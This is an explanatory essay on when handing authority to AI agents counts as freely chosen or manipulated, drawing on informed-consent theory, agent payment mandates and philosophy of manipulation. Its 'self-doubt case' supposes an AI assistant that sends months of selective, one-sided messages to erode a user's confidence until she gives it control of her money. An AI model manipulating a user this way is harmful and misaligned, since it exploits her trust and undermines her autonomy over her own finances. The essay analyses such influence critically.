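# Telling freely chosen delegation to AI apart from manipulated delegation

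## What handing authority to an AI system involves

Delegation means giving another the authority to decide or act on one's behalf. People have long delegated to lawyers, brokers and relatives, and they now also delegate to AI agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry it out through other software. Most of these agents run on large language models. An agent may book travel, write and run code, pay bills or manage investments. The person usually grants the authority by ticking a box or signing a form, and the provider records her agreement. That record shows little about how she came to agree. She may have thought the matter through, or a designer or the system itself may have steered her. Medical ethicists, philosophers, lawyers and engineers have all worked on how to tell such cases apart, but they mostly considered human helpers or older machines, and their answers conflict.

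### Execution, recommendation and decision

Suppose Mira has an AI assistant with access to her bank and investment accounts. If she decides to put $500 into savings and the assistant makes the transfer, she has handed over the execution. If the assistant compares savings accounts and recommends one, she still makes the decision. If the assistant picks the account and moves the money, it has made the decision.

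Engineers made similar distinctions long before language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Automation researchers commonly divide work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can fully automate the last stage and leave the choice of action to a person.

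In practice, whoever executes a task always makes some of the decisions about it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe delegation as a transfer of authority to execute a task, and add that the user also gives up considerable discretion over how the agent performs it. They regard this as unavoidable because people delegate in short, loose instructions. If Mira writes "sell enough shares to cover the tax bill", the agent has to decide which shares to sell and when.

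Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divide decisions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and attributed each to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. People may not divide financial decisions in the same way, since a coder can usually run the program and see whether it works.

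Who decides also affects who answers for the outcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegation is more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns responsibility and authority and so involves accountability for the outcome. If Mira follows a bad recommendation, she is responsible because she made the choice, but if the assistant chose the fund, her responsibility rests on her having authorised it to choose, so how she came to authorise it matters a good deal.

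### Single approval, standing authority and revocation

The simplest permission covers one action. For example, Mira sees the amount and the payee, then approves the payment. Standing authority covers future decisions without requiring approval for each one.

Payment standards now let users either approve each purchase or give permission in advance. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by software agents, a user in "direct" mode sees the exact checkout and approves it. In "autonomous" mode, she approves constraints beforehand, and the agent later assembles a purchase and signs for it on her behalf. The companion document, AP2's *Agent Authorization*, calls the advance permission an "open mandate" and the permission for a particular transaction a "closed mandate". One of its examples of an open mandate covers only a single pair of limited-edition gold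 sneakers, bought from a listed merchant within one hour. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task.

Standing authority over money can be far wider than that. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for tying agents to accountable owners, gives the example of a user who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two dates, after which the permission lapses. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other ways to limit a delegation: conditions on when the agent may use it, a cap on how far the agent can pass its authority down a chain of other agents, or a rule that several people must approve. These limits all apply to a class of decisions. Mira cannot weigh the individual decisions when she signs, because most of them have not come up yet.

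Revocation is the withdrawal of a delegation. *Delegation Rights* (2026) includes it in its definition of a user's right to act through a machine, on the ground that delegation that can't be revoked begins to resemble handing over the account. A permission with an end date lapses even if the user has forgotten it, but to revoke a permission, the user has to remember that it exists, find the switch, and believe that they would be better off without the assistant.

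She also has to notice that something is wrong. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about ways in which agents depart from what users expect, and the failures that participants rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. Some users do keep watch. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users stopped approving every step but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. However, even prompt revocation doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, and Tomašev and colleagues count a financial trade among the tasks whose effects a user cannot undo.

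Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, calls AP2's mandates a "durable record of consent". They are good evidence of what the user approved. The specification requires the approval screen to run on deterministic code, so that a language model cannot forge her agreement, and relies on that screen to obtain her informed consent. Merchants and payment firms then check signatures and confirm that the purchase fits the constraints, but these checks do not show why she agreed.

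### What people want to delegate

One survey suggests that people distinguish between letting an AI system carry out a task and letting it make the decisions. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, from travel to mental health, and showed each respondent one scenario from each area, for a total of 2,601 evaluations. Respondents stated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. They also rated their trust in the AI, how much collaboration the task needed, and how far they would want the AI to lead.

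Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of evaluations, none of it in 16.0%, and part of it in the rest. Personal finance divided people more than most areas did, with the third-highest share of answers in favour of complete automation (17.0%, behind communication and travel) and the second-highest share against any automation (18.7%, behind mental health).

Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to automate. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about 0.47 more points of desired automation. A wish for the AI to lead also predicted a desire for more automation, though less strongly (0.20). The amount of collaboration that respondents thought a task needed had no detectable relation to desired automation, so people who wanted the AI to do more of the work did not, on the whole,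 see less need for their own involvement.

Wheeler and colleagues coded 2,156 written answers from respondents about how the AI should perform the task. Of these, 66.2% asked for help or joint work, 48.0% asked the AI to act or to produce the result itself, and a quarter contained both requests. One respondent wanted a health assistant to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers call this preference bounded autonomy, meaning that the AI carries out much of the task while the person keeps authority at important points.

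The evidence about authority is the weakest part of this finding. The survey didn't ask who should have the final say. The researchers drew that theme from written answers, only 8.8% of which explicitly kept approval, choice or override for the person. People who wanted no automation weren't asked the question that prompted those answers. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the participants knew AI well. The results also apply less directly to Mira, because the five finance tasks were analysing financial reports, bringing account information together, managing subscriptions, budgeting and looking after credit, and none had an agent investing anyone's savings. Still, the results show that "she wanted the AI to do it" is ambiguous, because a person can want the work done for her without wanting to give up the choice.

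### Autonomy, influence and reliance

In engineering, and in AP2, "autonomous" describes a machine that works without supervision, but philosophers apply the word to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulative or distorting forces. Prunkl's *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) divides it into authenticity (whether a person's beliefs and values are really hers) and agency (whether she can act on them and has meaningful options). From here on, an autonomous decision is one that is the person's own, though accounts disagree about what that requires.

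Rational persuasion means influencing someone by offering reasons they can weigh. If the assistant shows Mira that she paid $340 in late fees last year and that automatic payment would have avoided them, it has given her a reason that she can check or decide she does not care about.

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by a threat she cannot reasonably resist. A bank that froze Mira's wages until she accepted its assistant would be coercing her. She might fully understand her position and still have no real choice.

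Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that goes wrong in some way. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, writes that manipulation is pervasive but not well understood, and Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls separating it from other forms of power important and difficult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether everything between persuasion and coercion counts. Presumably some of it doesn't, since a pleasant colour on the sign-up page gives Mira no reasons and makes no threats, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Definitions also risk being circular. If an autonomous decision is one free of manipulation, and manipulation is whatever undermines autonomy, neither term helps to identify the other.

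Reliance is acting on a system's output or leaving a decision to it, whereas trust is an attitude. Reliance and permission can also occur separately. Mira might accept every recommendation without reading it, even though she never gave the assistant authority to decide, or she might sign a broad permission and then check every transaction.

### Three ways to sign the same form

Mira signs a permission that lets an AI assistant pay her bills, move money between her accounts and buy and sell investments without asking her each time, up to $2,000 a month, until she withdraws the permission. The wording and her signature are identical in each of three versions of the story.

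In the comparison case, Mira weighs the assistant against a human adviser and against carrying on alone. She reads what it will be able to do. She chooses the $2,000 limit herself, because she could afford to lose that much, and signs.

In the default case, she is opening an account and wants to get it done. The form has the permission already switched on and the limit filled in, and she signs the whole form at once. The switch to turn the permission off is several menus down, under a heading that does not mention money.

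In the self-doubt case, the assistant has only made recommendations so far. For months, its messages have dwelt on what Mira's own choices cost her, without mentioning the ones that turned out well. Every figure in the messages is correct. She begins to check small purchases with it, and then to apologise for them. When it offers to take over and suggests a limit of $2,000, she reads the form carefully, feels relieved and signs.

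In principle, Mira can revoke all three permissions. In the comparison case, she knows how to do so and when she would. In the default case, she may not know there is anything to revoke. In the self-doubt case, she will not revoke the permission even if the option is in plain view, because she no longer believes she could manage without the assistant.

Most people would say that something separates the comparison case from the other two, but an auditor with only the signed forms could not find it. More data on Mira's conduct might not help either, since Prunkl argues that observing users' behaviour is not enough to establish that a system manipulates them. The difference might lie in Mira's state of mind when she signs, meaning what she understands and whether she is free of others' control. It might lie in the influence on her, even if she understands everything. It might depend on whether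 she would stand by the permission once she saw how she came to give it. A lawyer might look instead at her relationship to the system, and at how far she had come to depend on it before it made its offer. Or perhaps only the result matters, and the permission is a good one if the assistant handles her money better than she would. These answers can conflict in a single case. If the assistant in the self-doubt case doubles Mira's savings, its months of selective messages look no better, but someone who judges by results alone has nothing to object to.

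## Free delegation as informed authorisation

Doctors need a patient's permission to operate, and researchers need a volunteer's permission to experiment on them. The doctrine of informed consent sets out when that permission is valid. Under this doctrine, the difference between Mira's three signatures would lie in her state of mind when she signed.

### The four conditions

Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept the list as a summary of what institutions require but reject it as a definition. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent even if nobody discloses anything to her. They argue that the emphasis on disclosure comes from malpractice law, which concerns the doctor's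 duties.

They instead propose four conditions for informed consent: the patient has substantial understanding, is substantially free of control by others, acts intentionally, and authorises a professional to do something. An informed refusal also requires the first three, so authorisation distinguishes consent from refusal.

The word "substantial" sets the bar below full autonomy. Faden and Beauchamp reject the view that nobody can ever obtain true informed consent, and they think many patients already give it. But "substantial" leaves the boundary vague. *Strong or weak consent in medical law?* (2025) treats consent as a matter of degree, running from a fully informed and voluntary decision down to a "yes" given with limited understanding or liberty. This may well describe people more accurately, but a bank still has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to let the assistant move the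 money.

Faden and Beauchamp wrote about medicine and research and prefer to keep the term "informed consent" for those fields. They accept that the concept could be broadened to any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as hiring an agent. Others have since studied consent outside medicine. *Towards a Design Toolkit of Informed Consent Models Across Fields* (Loosman and Nickel, 2022) begins with a team of engineers who must design a consent process for a financial app. The app reads users' bank accounts, coaches them on spending and can block part of their funds, so its users face much the same choice as Mira.

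### Authorising and assenting

Faden and Beauchamp describe a patient, John, who goes along with a treatment plan because the doctor ordered it. John assents to the plan but does not authorise it. They compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it.

To authorise someone is to use whatever right or power one has in a situation to give them the right to act. The person who authorises also takes on some responsibility for what the other then does. Depending on the circumstances, the two share responsibility for the consequences or she bears all of it, as long as the other person isn't negligent. She has to understand and intend both the transfer of authority and the responsibility she takes on.

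By this standard, someone who clicks "Accept" to dismiss a dialogue box has probably only assented. Stone (2025) describes a similar view of consumer contracts, on which blanket assent to unknown terms is too thin to matter morally and the seller's standard terms are a form of private lawmaking. Mira, in the comparison case, does much more than assent. She sets the limit at an amount she could afford to lose, which suggests she expects to bear the losses herself.

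Faden and Beauchamp argue that a patient can autonomously authorise a plan that was entirely the doctor's idea, so they disagree with writers who equate informed consent with shared decision-making. By the same reasoning, the fact that the assistant suggested both the arrangement and the $2,000 limit doesn't count against the permission in the self-doubt case.

### Handing over every decision

A person can authorise one carefully described procedure or authorise someone to act within general guidelines. Faden and Beauchamp add that a patient could, in an uncommon situation, autonomously authorise her physician to make all decisions about her treatment. Their account does not rule out very broad standing authority, provided that the person gives it autonomously.

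Many people seem to think of consent this way. In a survey that Faden and Beauchamp discuss, one of the most popular answers from the American public was that informed consent means letting the doctor do whatever is necessary or best. Faden and Beauchamp consider these answers discouraging. The patient in their example may also leave the decisions to her doctor, but she does so by choice, knowing that they are hers to make.

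Prunkl applies similar reasoning to AI in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*. In the paper's example, Sarah is busy, so she asks her friend John to do the grocery shopping and choose what he wants. She has delegated the choice but hardly given up her autonomy, since nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he bought. Prunkl concludes that delegating to a person or an AI system does not amount to giving up autonomy, as long as the delegation is voluntary and based on informed consent.

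Prunkl then supposes that Sarah has no time to shop and no choice but to ask for help, which makes it less clear that her request is voluntary. Everyone depends on other people and on things like electricity, so Prunkl doesn't think dependence settles the matter, and asks instead whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. This is harder to answer than whether Sarah agreed, and Prunkl doesn't say how to answer it.

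The shopping example is also an easy case, because it concerns a single errand and Sarah sees the result when John unpacks the bags. Mira's permission continues until she withdraws it, and she may not recognise a bad investment until much later. The shopping example shows that delegation and autonomy are compatible, but not that a given user has met the two provisos.

### Consent that satisfies the rules

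Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation from "effective consent", which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. Either can occur without the other.

They illustrate this with Carol, a nineteen-year-old who agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin after long discussions with the transplant team. Her decision is well informed and her own, but her consent is not effective because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. The opposite failure, consent that is effective but uninformed, is probably more common. Under a North Carolina statute that they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. Even if the doctor had told the patient nothing, the consent was valid if a reasonable person would have agreed once informed.

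Permission screens for AI agents produce effective consent. A payment system can check that the user saw the screen, that the signature is hers and that the purchase falls within her limits, but not whether she understood. Bair (2026), in *Grammar of ‘understanding’ in informed consent*, observes that medical institutions likewise organise consent around the transfer of information and presume that understanding follows from adequate disclosure.

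Splitting a permission into parts may not help. *TwiC or treat?* discusses patients who learn that researchers may enrol them in unspecified future trials and who can refuse in advance. According to the paper, even participants who consent to every intervention and every use of their data have not autonomously authorised their part in the research. Similarly, Mira could tick separate boxes for bills, transfers and trades without considering whether she wants a machine to run her finances.

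Rules are still necessary, because no bank can examine each customer's mind. Faden and Beauchamp suggest that, other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it leads to more autonomous authorisations, turns away fewer people who have given one, and lets through fewer people who have not. Suppose the bank delayed every new permission by a day, a rule that some medical institutions have used. Mira might then notice the permission and cancel it in the default case. The delay would make no difference in the self-doubt case, because she has been losing confidence for months and a day won't restore it. To apply the test, though, the bank would need an independent way to find out which customers had authorised autonomously.

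### What people read before they accept

People can give effective consent to terms they don't understand. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to sign up for a new social network called NameDrop. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* gives the number of students as 543. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the network to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 93% agreed to them and 98% missed the planted clauses.

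The same researchers later tested 500 adults aged 50 and over, whom one might expect to be more careful. York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another body part in exchange for the service. The participants also faced a data-sharing clause, which is more worrying because a company might actually use it. That clause could affect their eligibility for jobs, bank loans and insurance.

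Shoppers spending their own money behave no differently from the people in these experiments, who had little at stake. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying the licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it.

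These studies concern long legal documents, whereas a permission screen for an AI agent may have only a few lines. Someone who skips the terms of service may still know that she has let the agent pay her bills. The results give good reason to doubt that clicking "I agree" shows knowledge of all the terms, but they don't show that users misunderstand the main power they are granting.

*Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud* (Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, 2020) reports four studies of how ordinary people respond to contracts formed through fraud. Clauses that consumers had not read when they signed still affected them psychologically afterwards, to their detriment. If a salesperson misled Mira about what the assistant could do, the small print might affect her in the same way, even though it played no part in her decision.

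### How much a person has to understand

If consent requires substantial understanding, a good deal of medical research lacks consent. Many volunteers believe that the doctors running a trial are choosing treatment to suit them, when treatment follows a fixed protocol. Researchers call this the therapeutic misconception. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, think it counts against Faden and Beauchamp's account. Few supporters of that account are willing to call all that research unethical, so they don't seem to apply their own standard.

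Miller and Wertheimer propose instead that consent is valid when people are treated fairly in making a decision that fits their preferences and values. How much they must understand depends on what they stand to lose. PRIM&R's *From the director informed consent fair transaction and fond remembrance*, a tribute to Wertheimer from an association for research ethics, explains the view through two trials of treatments for depression. In one, researchers randomly assign patients to one of two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. Some patients wrongly think that the doctor will pick the better one for them, despite a clear explanation. Miller and Wertheimer say it would be disrespectful to refuse these patients' consent, since the patients chose freely and the mistake is unlikely to harm them. In the other trial, some patients receive a placebo. The same mistake invalidates consent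 there, because a patient who makes it does not realise that she may go without treatment.

On this view, Mira's permission could be valid for some actions and not for others. In the default case, her poor understanding might not matter for bills she would have paid anyway, but it would matter for trades that could lose her savings. However, Miller and Wertheimer assume that researchers make a good-faith effort to explain and that someone regularly reviews the risks. Nobody has done either for Mira in this case.

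The director of PRIM&R objects that even if the risk is low, respect for people requires concern about whether they know that they are research subjects. Similarly, if the assistant chooses Mira's savings account, she arguably ought to know that it is making the choice instead of her, even if any mistake would cost her only a few dollars.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, separates what the person asking for consent must do from what the person giving it must know. Suppose officials dig up hazardous waste and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut through the site gets hurt. Who is responsible depends on whether the officials warned people as well as on what the pedestrian was thinking. Similarly, someone who asks for consent has a duty to put the other person in a good position to decide. If a patient agrees to have his prostate removed because his physician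 didn't mention that it will make him sterile, the physician cannot appeal to his consent.

Once the physician has explained properly, the patient can choose not to listen. Dougherty mentions people who tick a box to say they have read the terms when everyone knows they haven't. He thinks they take responsibility for their own ignorance if the terms are of reasonable length. So spending 51 seconds on NameDrop's terms would not by itself invalidate the students' consent.

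But some facts are so important that consent is invalid without them, however hard the other side tried to explain them. In another of Dougherty's cases, a medic finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50% risk of paralysis, and there are other options, but the two share no language. The medic mimes moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. Although the medic has done everything possible to explain, the refugee has not validly consented, because the refugee doesn't know the risk or the alternatives. The medic must instead act in the refugee's best interests.

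Informed authorisation seems the most useful standard for delegation. If the provider sets out the terms clearly and Mira skips the paragraph about exchange fees, that is her responsibility. But she can't validly consent without knowing that the assistant may trade her investments and could lose money, and that she could keep making the decisions herself.

### Whether ignorance undermines autonomy

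Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that everyone in this debate has the wrong reason for caring about information. On Taylor's view, a person is autonomous if she directs herself, and ignorance does not stop her from doing so. Taylor gives the example of Seamus, a Scotsman who has learned about North American animals from cartoons and thinks raccoons are the size of chipmunks. When he meets some ordinary raccoons, he calls the police to report monsters. Whether he directed himself to make the call depends on facts about him, not on the fact about raccoons that makes his belief false.

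Taylor holds that someone else's control is what undermines autonomy. Suppose a patient will not take any drug with sexual side effects. One physician knows that a drug has them and lies so that he will take it. Another sincerely believes that it has none. A third knows the truth but, out of laziness, gives him an incomplete list of side effects and does not care what he decides. The patient has the same false belief each time, but only the lying physician has usurped his autonomy, because only she set out to control his decision.

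Consent requires more than self-direction. Taylor imagines a woman whose religion forbids cutting the skin and who agrees to a biopsy because she thinks it involves only a tube down her throat. She directed herself in agreeing, but she did not consent to an incision.

The argument about Seamus is weaker than it looks. Taylor accepts that the physician's intention, a fact outside the patient, can affect whether the patient is autonomous, and so has to add that outside facts count only if they concern the patient's own mental states. A defender of Faden and Beauchamp could reasonably ask why a person's grasp of what she is doing should not count too. In practice, the two views would often require the same things, since Taylor wants patients both to consent and to do so autonomously. They differ when nobody intends to control anyone, which may be the usual case with an AI system.

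### Systems that nobody can fully predict

The developers of AI agents can't predict what an agent will do in every situation. If they don't fully understand it, neither does a user like Mira, so it may seem that no one can give informed consent to delegate to one.

If consent required knowing the effects of what one agrees to, nobody could consent to take an experimental drug, since the purpose of a trial is to find out what the drug does. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, use this example to argue that a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Consent changes what another person may do without violating her rights, so she has to know which rights she is waiving. Their examples include authorising a broker to sell one's shares, which a client can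 do without knowing how the broker decides when to sell.

This suggests that, to give standing authority, Mira needs to know which powers she is giving, what they cover, and how to take them back. Millum and Bromwich don't list the last item, but it is a natural addition if a permission has no end date. Mira doesn't need to know how the model works or which shares it will buy in March.

Even "which powers" can be hard to determine. In one of Millum and Bromwich's cases, Vincent agrees to let a doctor put a needle in his arm. He pictures the thin needle used for drawing blood, but the doctor uses a much larger one for a muscle biopsy, and Vincent would have refused if he had looked. Millum and Bromwich argue that both parties must have the same sub-category in mind, even if they don't picture the same object. The word "investments" is at least as broad as "needle". If Mira has index funds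 in mind and the assistant buys options, it is doubtful that she gave it permission to buy them.

Millum and Bromwich also leave risk off their list, whereas Dougherty, more convincingly, includes it. Someone who knows exactly which powers she has granted, but believes that the assistant cannot lose money, has missed something essential. Dougherty does not require her to understand every risk in detail. It can be enough to know that things may go badly, roughly how badly, and how likely that is.

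A spending limit answers part of this. Mira knows that the assistant can move at most $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year. She will find it harder to judge how likely a bad outcome is, and the provider may not know either. Dougherty compares a researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900, when nobody knew the danger, with one who did so in 2000 without mentioning the danger. Only the patient in 2000 can complain that the researcher failed to disclose it. By the same reasoning, a provider need not warn Mira about faults that no one has discovered. But the provider does know that its system is hard to predict, so it should tell her that.

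The objection therefore fails against narrow permissions with firm limits, but has more force against broad ones. If Mira told the assistant to manage her money however it thought best, she would have little idea of the range of things it might do. Dougherty discusses a person who agrees to let a friend surprise her. If the friend punches her, she can fairly say that she didn't agree to that. A broad permission plausibly covers only the kinds of action the person had at least vaguely in mind, and with an unfamiliar system there may be very few of these.

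### Mira's three permissions

In the comparison case, Mira meets all four conditions. She knows what the assistant may do, has looked at the alternatives and has chosen the limit herself. Nobody controls her, she means to sign, and she accepts that the losses will be hers.

In the default case, she meant to open an account. If she never noticed the pre-set switch, she neither intended to authorise trades nor understood that she was doing so. Her consent therefore fails whether or not the switch also controls her. Taylor would say that she directed herself in signing the form but did not consent to the trading. Her consent may still be effective, because she signed and the bank can argue that a reasonable person would have read the page.

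The self-doubt case is harder. Mira reads the form carefully, understands the powers and the limit, and intends to grant them. Her relief might mean she thinks she will no longer be responsible, when authorising would leave her with some responsibility. But people often feel relieved when they hire an accountant, and we don't usually take that as a sign they have misunderstood the arrangement.

Mira is mistaken about the alternative. She knows she could go on managing her own money, but months of one-sided messages have led her to think she would do it badly. Dougherty requires knowledge of the alternatives, though it is unclear whether underrating one is enough to invalidate consent. Taylor's position is clearer. Someone who agrees to date Jill only because a third person lied about Jack's availability has still consented, but the consent lacks authority because the liar controlled it. One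 might also question whether Mira's wish for help is authentic, since, as Blog of the APA's *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026) notes, the way a preference formed can make consent less than fully effective.

Under Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, the case depends mainly on whether Mira was substantially free of control by others. No one threatened her, and every figure she saw was correct. If the messages still controlled her, they did so through what they left out and how long they went on. Calling that control requires an account of what makes an influence manipulative.

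## Manipulation as a fault in the influence

In the self-doubt case, Mira understands the permission and intends to give it. If something is wrong with it, the fault may lie in the messages that led her to sign. On this view, two people could sign with the same beliefs and feelings, and only one permission would be defective, because someone manipulated the person who gave it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya after failing to persuade her with reasons. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her or threaten to sulk. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice, a tactic people often call gaslighting. The self-doubt case closely follows this last pattern, since the messages wear down Mira's confidence before the assistant offers to decide for her.

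Most people would call all ten tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what the tactics have in common. Many definitions of manipulation refer to the manipulator's intentions, and it is unclear whether an AI assistant has any. For now, we will assume that people at the provider designed both the form and the messages to get more customers to hand over control.

### Influence that people do not notice

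Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. They call an influence covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. They accept that this manipulation can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to autonomy.

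*Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) opens with an example that fits this definition. In 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. They wanted to see whether the emotions users expressed would change. A user who saw fewer cheerful posts had little chance of working out why. People cannot weigh or resist an influence they don't notice, so the definition also explains why manipulation might threaten autonomy.

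However, the target of nagging, a guilt trip or peer pressure usually knows what is happening. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That reply doesn't account for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parent knows what the teenager wants.

Mira can see every message the assistant sends, but to notice what the messages leave out, she would have to go through her own records and count the decisions that turned out well. That isn't easy, so the influence is plausibly hidden. This is less clear in the default case. Mira would have found the switch if she had read the form, but she was in a hurry, and the designer could have predicted that.

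### Trickery

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Deception is then the kind of manipulation that works through false beliefs. The standard example is Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, groundless suspicion and irrational jealousy.

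The relevant ideals are those the manipulator himself accepts. Iago manipulates Othello because he tries to make him believe what Iago knows is false. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* notes that this approach avoids disputes about what autonomy is, so the definition isn't circular. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard. Anne Barnhill adds that the lapse must typically or probably be against the influenced person's interests.

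Cohen considers Noggle's view perhaps the most compelling in the literature, because it allows for harmless influences that give no reasons. Dressing smartly for an interview influences the interviewer without an argument, but nobody would normally call it manipulation. Noggle asks whether the influencer is trying to put the other person in a better or worse position to decide. A vivid chart of Mira's late fees might put her in a better position if it helped her appreciate a cost she had been ignoring. Months of messages about nothing but her failures put her in a worse one, because they keep her attention on part of her record and leave her embarrassed about small purchases that don't warrant it.

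Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that people can manipulate with true statements, so the provider could not settle the matter by answering that every figure was correct. Breakey describes a persuader who sincerely believes her conclusion and argues for it soundly, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because she fears it would lead the listener to the wrong answer. Her method works only as long as the listener doesn't know about it. Putting the best arguments first is acceptable, because nobody has time to say everything. The assistant had months, though, and lack of time is a weaker excuse in long or repeated exchanges.

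Breakey makes an exception when the listener has compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as with a salesperson. So it matters whether Mira saw the assistant as an adviser or as a product advertising itself. If the provider called it her assistant, the provider has little basis for objecting that she saw it as an adviser.

The trickery view has trouble with cases like this one from Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. He is manipulating her, but he isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Klenk also describes a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat salad and does not care whether they reason badly when choosing it. The provider in the default case might similarly say that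 it wanted Mira's signature and did not care what she believed.

### Pressure short of coercion

Mark's threat to Carola looks more like pressure. In 1986, Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King described a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms. He could have refused, although it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King placed such cases between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion.

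The definition of manipulation as pressure covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which the first two definitions miss. It doesn't cover Iago, who doesn't need to pressure Othello. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation takes this form, so Iago isn't a counterexample to their view.

In the default case, the only pressure on Mira is the nuisance of finding the switch later. In the self-doubt case, the assistant makes no threats and does not sulk, but she has begun to apologise to it, so she may care about its approval much as the patient cares about the physician's. The messages put some pressure on her, but probably not enough to explain why she signed, since she signed with relief rather than giving in as the patient did.

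### Failing to track reasons

Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's ability to reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that it need not do either. In his example, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life is worth living only if God exists. Hoping that Jacques will kill himself, James gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated Jacques, even though he used only good arguments.

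In another of Gorin's cases, an elderly patient insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile. Like Mira, she hears only correct figures. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, though he could have said that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and continues to think well of him.

Gorin's own proposal is that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. As Cohen sets out the definition, an influencer who does not use coercion manipulates someone if any one of four conditions holds:

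1. He believes she lacks sufficient reason to do what he wants.
2. He believes she has sufficient reason, but that is not what moves him.
3. Her reason does move him, but he gets her to act for a different one.
4. He uses a means that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default.

The fourth condition covers the default case. The provider might object that a switch has to start in some position, so any form would influence Mira. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of objection with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway to a job interview. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

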